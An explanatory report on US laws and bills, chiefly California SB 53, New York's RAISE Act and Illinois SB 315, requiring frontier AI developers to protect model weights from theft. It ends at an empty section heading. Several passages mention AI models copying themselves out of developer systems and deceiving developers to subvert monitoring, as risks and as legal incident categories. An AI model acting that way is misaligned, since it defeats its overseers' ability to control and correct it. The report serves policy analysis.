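# Laws and Bills Requiring Frontier AI Developers to Secure Their Models

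## What would a security law for AI developers protect, and how can a law require protection?

A frontier AI security law requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to protect those models from theft. Since 2025, three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that touch on the subject. Congress has enacted nothing comparable for private developers in general, though its members have written several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act of 2026, and it has instructed the Defense Department on AI security. Most of these texts apply to a "frontier developer", which usually means anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one above a financial threshold that varies by text. In California, it is $500 million in annual revenue.

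### Model weights and what a thief gains

These laws try to protect a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model turns a question into an answer. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

A copy of the weights is valuable because they contain the result of nearly everything the developer paid for. The research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that reproducing a model from scratch requires the computing power, training data and research advances that went into it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit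 into, and computers to run the model on. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so 750,000 words of output cost less than five dollars at that 2024 price.

The thief also escapes many of the developer's safeguards, because they are separate programs that run around the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a statement from the maker of the Claude models, describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its public models and block requests such as writing malware. A thief running the model on their own machines avoids those classifiers and any monitoring, and has no account for the developer to close. The model may still refuse some requests, because developers also train refusals into the weights, but further training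 can remove them. The developer also can't take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. The candidates were a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Developers have other secrets, but the laws mostly don't cover them. One reason is that weights are easier to define and protect. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a model weight in a single sentence. Know-how is harder to define. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques that improve AI systems are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of them away. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them out. Most employees can also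 do their work through software that never shows them the full file.

A rival can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a great many questions and trains a different model on the answers. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks on weights, but the usual legal wording, such as "unauthorized modification or transfer" of weights in SB 53, doesn't describe it well because distillation doesn't transfer any weights.

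Most of the texts further limit what must be protected to *unreleased* weights, which some call "nonpublic". Once a developer has put a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, guarding its own copy achieves nothing. Weights still count as unreleased if they stay on the developer's servers, even when millions of people use the model through a website or an app.

The category also includes models the public never uses, and these may be the worst ones to lose. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from mid-2026, lists several kinds: versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing; models that researchers have trained to deceive or cheat, to study that behaviour; and versions tuned to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. Some never get a full safety evaluation, because nobody plans to release them.

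### The thieves, and how well developers can stop them

Lawmakers are concerned about theft by criminals, insiders and foreign states. Insiders, such as a bribed engineer, matter because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop is hard to distinguish from an insider. Since 2026, developers have also had reason to plan for a model running inside the company copying itself out. Anthropic now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk alongside ordinary theft. SB 53's phrase "internal or external parties" plainly covers an employee, but it is less clear whether it covers a model.

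States are the hardest case. RAND and the 32 experts it interviewed listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to planting a job candidate to armed break-in, and sorted attackers by which of these they could carry out. From that came five security levels (SL), which have become the common vocabulary of the debate:

- **SL1** likely stops amateurs and untargeted mass attacks.
- **SL2** likely stops most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort.
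- **SL3** likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4** likely stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The requirements increase more sharply at the higher levels. RAND's model system has two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered that no one could yet reach SL5, and expected that developers would need help from the national security agencies to do so. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

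The latest published judgement of the leading developers' security dates from December 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, around the middle of the scale. On that rating, they can keep out criminals but not a determined state. The evidence is limited, and the rating covers only those two companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. RAND itself warned that deciding which real systems meet a level is difficult and even controversial.

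However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Some months earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had placed frontier companies at roughly SL3. Mehta notes that Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its defences would not hold against sophisticated insiders or the more advanced state hackers.

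That concession came after considerable effort. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Further steps on Rosen's list of remedies, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees near sensitive information, would slow research down. A company in a race has reason to delay such measures, and the argument for legislation roughly starts there. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

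### Six ways to require protection

Legislatures have six main tools for requiring security, ranging from mild to severe. The sample clauses below, one for each tool, are invented. To see how the tools differ, imagine a developer that keeps its unreleased weights on a server that 2,000 employees can open with a password.

The mildest tool is a **disclosure duty**:

> A developer shall publish a description of how it protects unreleased model weights.

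The imaginary developer obeys this clause by describing its password, and breaks the law only if it stays silent or lies. Any pressure to improve has to come from readers of the description, such as customers, investors and journalists. They may not get to read much, because a detailed account of a company's defences also helps attackers. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity, their trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must explain the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

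An **own-plan duty** adds four words or so:

> A developer shall write and publish a plan for protecting unreleased model weights, *and comply with it*.

A law can instead require a developer to write a security plan and follow it. Keeping the weights on an open server would then violate a plan that limits access to fifty people, but not one that mentions only passwords. The developer sets its own standard and can lower it later by rewriting the plan. SB 53 works this way. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

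With an **outside audit**, somebody other than the developer looks at the server:

> Once a year a developer shall hire an independent auditor, open its security records to that auditor, and send the findings to the Attorney General.

How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own plan will pass a weak plan that was faithfully carried out. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would require more. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed private assessor, called an "independent verification organization", within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The assessor would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's safeguards are *adequate* to the risk, so it could report the 2,000 employees as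 a deficiency whatever the plan allowed. Illinois also requires audits but has no licensing scheme for the auditors.

The remaining tools are **protection standards**, meaning that someone other than the developer decides how much security is enough. The vaguest of them is a duty of **reasonable care**:

> A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent the unauthorized copying of unreleased model weights.

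Under a standard of reasonable care, a court decides, often after a theft, what a careful developer would have done. It would normally consider what comparable companies do, what the missing precaution would have cost and what harm the developer could foresee. The imaginary developer would probably lose. A case against a developer that gave access to 200 people would be much harder to decide, because experts disagree. Some of those RAND interviewed said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on the word "reasonable".

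A **minimum standard set by an agency** settles such questions in advance:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall set minimum security requirements for unreleased model weights, and every developer shall meet them.

If the agency writes a rule that limits access to fifty people, a server open to more is illegal from the day the rule takes effect, whether or not anyone steals anything. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a scheme, modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. RAND's five security levels could supply text for such a rule, though RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts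 agreed much less about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, than about the lower ones.

At the severe end stands the **licence or government order**:

> No one may train a frontier model without a licence from the Secretary, who may at any time order a licensee to strengthen its security.

Licensing requires a developer to get permission first, so a regulator who finds its server security inadequate can block a training run, whereas the five milder clauses let the government object only after the developer has gone ahead. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a 2023 framework. The president can also issue orders under existing powers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the security of the leading labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Some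 orders demand less. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, imposed a disclosure duty by making developers report to the government how they protected their weights. A White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary testing scheme.

### From draft to binding rule

Most of these texts are not laws, though news reports often call them all that. A **discussion draft** is a text that legislators circulate for comment before filing a bill. The Great American AI Act was released as a discussion draft in June 2026, and its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, presented it as the start of a conversation. An **introduced bill** has a number and a sponsor and goes to a committee, which most bills never get past. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a security guide for AI developers, reached this stage in June 2025.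 **Committee approval** means that the committee has voted, often after rewriting the bill, to send it to the full chamber, which may never take it up.

**Enactment** requires both chambers to pass the same text and the president or governor to sign it or, where the constitution allows a bill to become law unsigned, to let the deadline for a decision pass. A **veto** sends the bill back, and in Congress and in California overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A Congress lasts two years, and the present one ends on January 3, 2027. Any federal bill still pending then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Some proposals are instead included in the defence authorization act, which Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Defense Department to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys.

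New York governors sometimes agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature will soon pass a second one changing it, on terms the two sides have already settled. The second bill is called a **chapter amendment** because each new statute in New York becomes a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws. Until the amendment is enacted, the original version is the law on the books. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act on this basis in December 2025, so descriptions of the act written before the amendment can be badly out of date.

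Many statutes leave details to be settled after enactment through **agency rulemaking**, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. This commonly takes a year or more. The Great American AI Act, for instance, would let the Secretary of Commerce define when a change to a model is "substantial". For a minimum security standard, the rulemaking matters most, because the statute may contain little more than an instruction to write the standard.

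The table lists the main texts by the date of the first step in the status column.

| Date | Text | Status in December 2026 | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (federal) | Published outline, not a bill | Licence |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (federal) | Issued; revoked January 2025 | Disclosure duty, to the government |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Protection standard ("reasonable"), own-plan duty, outside audit |
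| June 2025 | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (federal) | Introduced | None on developers; instruction to the NSA |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Enacted | Disclosure duty, own-plan duty |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Enacted; chapter amendment in 2026 | Disclosure duty, own-plan duty |
| December 2025 | Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (federal) | Enacted | Instruction to the Defense Department, aimed at its suppliers |
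| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Disclosure duty, own-plan duty, outside audit |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Disclosure duty, outside audit |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed, not enacted | Federal security duties |

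## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require for model weights?

The three state laws treat model weights in almost identical words because New York and Illinois copied California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the chapter amendment, S.8828, on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), replaces the entire December 2025 text. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July, and the Daily Herald reported that Illinois had modeled it on the California and New York bills.

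As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some of the Illinois duties start a year later. These include the duty to write a frontier AI framework, which contains everything the act requires on the security of weights. During 2027, a developer in Illinois must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act does not require it to protect its weights.

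### The clause on weights

All three laws list ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover, and weight security is the seventh. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices" for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same item word for word. The laws contain little else about securing weights.

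The clause covers only the weights of frontier models. The computing that counts toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a test version of a frontier model without safeguards also qualifies. A model that the developer trained from scratch with less computing than the threshold falls outside the clause, however capable it is.

None of the laws defines "unreleased", although its natural reading covers the weights of a model that the public uses only through a website. A developer who wanted a lighter duty could argue that a commercial model's weights lose their protection on launch day, because the same laws require developers to publish a "release date" for each model they deploy, including those offered only online. A one-line definition would have ruled this argument out, though it seems weak anyway because the clause applies "unreleased" to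 the weights and not to the model.

"Modification" covers sabotage, such as an insider secretly retraining a model to misbehave, and "transfer" covers theft. The clause leaves out access, although the same laws include "unauthorized access" in their definition of a critical safety incident. An intruder who runs an internal model on the developer's own machines can use its abilities without moving or changing the weights.

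The clause also refers only to "cybersecurity" practices, so a developer could complete this part of its framework without mentioning guards, locks or staff vetting. RAND's list of attacks, however, included break-ins and planted job candidates.

### How a published plan becomes a legal duty

Each law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" mean the developer must follow its framework as well as disclose it. In all three states, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The official digest at the head of SB 53 summarizes the duty as writing, implementing and publishing a framework, and omits compliance.

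A developer can break the law even if nobody steals its weights. For example, if its framework requires two employees to approve any copying of weights to another machine, the developer breaks the law when an engineer makes a copy alone, even for an innocent experiment.

None of the three laws sets a level of protection that the plan must reach. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the July 2025 version of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the enacted version doesn't either. However, a few passages come close to setting a minimum.

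The first of the ten subjects a developer must describe is how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a developer writes that it meets a particular outside standard for weights, it has to meet that standard. But the developer chooses the standard, and a developer that explains why it follows none has arguably described its approach too.

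The California and New York legislatures also declared that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That sounds like the reasonable-care standard of negligence law, but it appears in the legislative findings, not among the duties, and the penalty clauses don't refer to it.

New York's law is slightly stricter about what a developer must write. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A single vague sentence on weights might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. A developer that left out weights altogether could be penalized in all three states, since each law penalizes failure to publish a "compliant" document. The laws set no minimum level for the security that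 the developer describes.

A developer can also revise its promises. It has thirty days after making a material change to publish it, so it could relax its security and not tell the public for up to a month. It must give a reason for the change, but no official has the power to reject that reason as inadequate.

### Misleading statements and blacked-out passages

The laws also prohibit frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. A large developer would violate this ban, as well as the own-plan duty, if it claimed in its framework to keep its weights on an isolated network when it knew that it didn't. But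 the ban applies only to statements, so a developer can stay silent about its weaknesses.

All three states also permit the same redactions. One permitted ground is the developer's own cybersecurity, so developers are likely to redact much of what they write about weights. A redacted promise still seems to be binding, because the developer must comply with its framework and may redact only the copy it publishes. Enforcing that promise could be difficult, because although the developer must keep the full text for five years, none of the laws expressly entitles the attorney general to read it on request. A prosecutor who suspected a breach would have to use ordinary investigative powers, and would need some reason to open an investigation.

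### Who must comply

The framework requirement, which is the only requirement these laws place on weights, applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model they deploy and report critical safety incidents. A start-up could therefore raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as any on the market and store its weights carelessly without violating any of these laws, as long as it stayed under the revenue threshold. These laws also set no penalty for smaller developers that fail to publish those facts or report incidents, because the fines in all three apply only to large frontier developers.

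The laws also don't cover companies that only store weights for someone else. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. A cloud company may therefore hold a complete copy of a frontier model without any duty under these laws. The developer's framework can include requirements for its cloud supplier, but if the supplier is careless, the state can take action only against the developer.

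New York also limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities. The geographical limit will rarely matter for large commercial developers, because they sell their models everywhere.

### The supervisors

California has no dedicated supervisor for AI developers. Its Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports, and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. The Office can adopt regulations under the act only to accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's. The Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, but the law doesn't require it to review which incidents must be reported.

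New York created a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact, and the developer must renew it every two years. The act gives the office no grounds for turning a developer away, although the requirement resembles a licence. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid share.

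The office's more important power is to make rules. It may adopt the regulations it needs to carry out the act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. The statement that developers file must also contain "all the information required by the office", which could extend to questions about security. The office could plausibly use these powers to learn much more about how developers guard their weights. The powers do not clearly allow it to set a minimum level of protection, because the additional requirements concern what developers report and publish.

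Illinois gave the job to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, together with the attorney general. It adopted New York's disclosure statement and fees, but requires developers to renew the statement every year. The act contains no general rulemaking clause. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an outside audit.

### Illinois's yearly audit

A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or ninety days after it first qualifies as large. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted framework. Because the auditor's notes would be worth stealing, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no copies.

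The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so an auditor ought to discover that the developer isn't following the two-person approval rule. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether two-person approval is enough. But the report must also contain "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", so a conscientious auditor has some room to comment on weak arrangements. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the act doesn't mention experts in information security.

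Within thirty days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act also allows redactions if officials ask to see the report itself. Yet it exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected the state to receive some.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York act omits both outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. California's law doesn't require outside audits either, but it does protect whistleblowers. In the Governor of California's announcement of the signing of SB 53 (2025), the experts who had advised the state welcomed the law as a step toward "trust but verify". However, the law provides little verification of the security of weights.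 California officials depend on what developers publish, what employees tell them and what they can find out themselves.

The table compares the three laws. Where it gives the same answer for each state, the wording is the same or nearly so.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty on weights | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
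| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who must report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts for a reasonable belief |
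| Deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same | Same |
| Misleading statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about following the framework; good-faith exception | Same | Same |
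| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who sues | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
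| Rulemaking power | Only to accept federal reporting rules | General, including extra reporting and publication duties | No general power |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028, of compliance |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

### A theft in which nobody gets hurt

Suppose it is March 2028, when all three laws apply in full. A foreign intelligence service takes over an engineer's account at a large frontier developer and copies the weights of an unreleased model. The security team discovers the theft a month later. The service is now running the model in its own data centre, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has died or been injured.

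This is the event that a law on weight security exists to prevent, so one might expect the developer to have to tell the state. Whether it must depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three laws. It has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them (copies them out), and this "results in death or bodily injury".
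- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The theft matches the part about weights in every respect except that nobody has died or been injured, so it doesn't count. One can fairly say that the developer has also lost control of the stolen copy, but the part about loss of control likewise applies only if someone is physically harmed.

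The part about catastrophic risk gives a lawyer more grounds for an argument, because it includes damage to property. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. All three laws define property as "tangible or intangible", and the weights of a leading model may well be worth more than $1 billion. But a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it is debatable whether it has lost any property. A fall in its share price wouldn't count, because the laws exclude the loss of value of equity.

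But this argument fails because the damage must also come from an incident involving a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. In the example, people stole the model and it did nothing itself, so saying that it evaded its developer's control would be a strained reading.

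The model also didn't deceive anyone, so the last part of the definition doesn't apply either. The developer therefore has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't change this, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act was broader as first passed. According to Alston & Bird, it treated unauthorized disclosure of weights as reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm.

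If the model had instead copied itself out of the developer's systems and deceived the monitoring software in the process, the developer would probably have to report it even without an injury, provided that the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws require no report of the hostile government's theft, although the weights could end up on the same foreign server in both cases.

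Or suppose the foreign service sent an AI agent to do the job, and the agent ran on an American developer's public model with no meaningful human oversight. A frontier model would then have carried out a cyberattack. The incident might qualify if the loss counted as more than $1 billion of property, but the duty to report would fall most naturally on the attacking model's developer, who may know nothing about the attack.

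The theft could also become reportable later if the service uses the model in an attack that kills someone, because the theft would then arguably have "resulted in" a death. California's deadline would start when the developer discovered this, and the deadlines in New York and Illinois would start when it had enough facts to reasonably believe it. But the developer can't see what happens on the thief's machines, so it might hear about the attack without learning that its model was involved.

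### What the states could still do about the theft

Theft alone doesn't put the developer in breach of these laws. An attorney general would have to compare the developer's conduct with its framework. If the developer promised in its framework that no single account could export weights, and the thief used one account to do it, the developer broke its promise and owes a penalty. A developer that promised only passwords and regular staff training, and provided both, complied with the law despite the theft.

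The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million in each state, or $3 million if all three attorneys general sue. Even $3 million is less than 4 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Several broken promises might count as several violations, but none of the laws specifies how to count them. A company that spends this much on training is more likely to care about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

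An attorney general would first have to learn of the theft, and in California an employee might report it. The whistleblower part of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that causes death, bodily injury "or damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't require the company to report anything. A security engineer who guards the weights should qualify. The developer then couldn't lawfully retaliate if the engineer told the attorney general that it had ignored its framework. If the developer had fully followed a weak framework, the engineer would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a "specific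 and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Illinois also protects employees, and its auditor might discover the theft while checking whether the developer followed its framework. The public might also notice if the developer suddenly rewrote the framework's section on weights, because it would have to publish the new version and a justification. The developer could redact the revealing parts on cybersecurity grounds, but it could not publicly assure customers that its protections had held, because that would be a materially misleading statement about how it manages risk.

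New York's office could probably use its power over reporting to require notice of any theft of frontier model weights, whether or not it causes injury, without a new law. California and Illinois would need a new law. This is an interpretation of the New York statute's text, and a developer might object that the legislature deliberately limited incident reports to cases of serious harm. However, the act introduces its examples of extra reporting with "including but not limited to", which supports the broader interpretation.

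### Other states

The Michigan Legislature's pending *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, has the most detailed clause on weights. It would require developers to describe the "physical, digital, and organizational security protection" that keeps insiders and third parties from unauthorized access to their models, where that access could create a critical risk. The clause covers guards and staff vetting, which the enacted laws leave out, and it covers access as well as copying. The bill also lets developers write their own protocol. They must "follow" the protocol they publish, but the bill sets no minimum for its contents.

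In other respects, Michigan's bill would go further than the three states' laws. It would cover developers that spend at least $100 million on computing in twelve months, including at least $5 million on a single model, whatever their revenue. It would therefore apply to a well-funded start-up with few sales. The attorney general could inspect unredacted documents on request. A yearly auditor would have to identify any passage of the protocol too unclear to show whether the developer had complied, which would discourage the vague promises invited by laws that let developers write their own plans. If a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. A judge might then order better security before a theft, which penalties for breaking one's own plan cannot achieve. The bill is weaker on incidents, because developers would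 set their own conditions for reporting them.

The bill has not become law. LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* records a favourable committee report in September 2025. The latest step listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* is from March 19, 2026, when the House sent the bill to its Committee on Communications and Technology. The legislative session ends at the end of 2026.

Virginia's SB 384, which became law on April 8, 2026, directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether licensing independent verification organizations is feasible. These are private assessors of the kind that the federal Great American AI Act would use. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), they would judge AI systems against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, and the commission's report was due on November 1, 2026. An early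 summary, LegiList's *SB 384* (2026), describes the licensing scheme itself, but the enacted version only requires the study. The act doesn't mention model weights. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it among enacted restrictions on developers and deployers, although it does not yet restrict anyone.

Connecticut law mentions the theft of weights, but only to protect whistleblowers. Since October 1, 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees. As in California's whistleblower rules, these include employees who deal with the risk of weight theft that causes death, injury or loss of property. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. Connecticut doesn't require safety frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) points out, so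 whistleblowers there have no published plan to compare with what their employer does.

Bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined rules for frontier developers with plans for protecting children, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. Utah's HB 286 drew the most attention. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in February that a House committee had approved it unanimously but that it still needed a final House vote. By then the Trump administration had written to the Utah Senate majority leader to oppose the bill.

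## Why did binding security duties drop out of the California and New York bills?

The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have required developers to protect their models to a "reasonable" level, before both states settled on transparency. California's bill, SB 1047, passed in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors had agreed to let her replace most of it. The current laws in both states only require developers to follow plans they write themselves.

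### The security clause in SB 1047

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Unlike the later state laws, it had no revenue threshold.

In its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed security as a developer's first duty. Section 22603(a)(1) would have required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe changes to the trained model, all in place before training began on a model covered by the bill. Administrative protections are rules for people, such as background checks and limits on who may approve copying the model. Physical protections include guards and locked rooms. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, mentions only "cybersecurity practices".

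The protections also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". Such an adversary combines hacking, physical intrusion and deception to establish itself inside an organisation's systems, usually to steal information or disrupt the organisation's work, or to get into position to do so later. In practice the term mostly refers to state hacking groups, so the legislature had in mind the attackers who are hardest to stop.

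SB 1047 would also have required developers to report some thefts of model weights even if nobody was hurt, which the three state laws don't require. A theft would have been reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service would probably have met that test. The developer would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

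For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 percent. For a model trained from scratch, that first maximum was at least $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. The attorney general could seek a penalty only if the violation had caused certain kinds of harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those harms included "theft or misappropriation of property", which plausibly covers stolen weights. A developer whose poor security allowed its weights to be stolen might therefore have owed a penalty for the theft alone.

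### How the clause changed between versions

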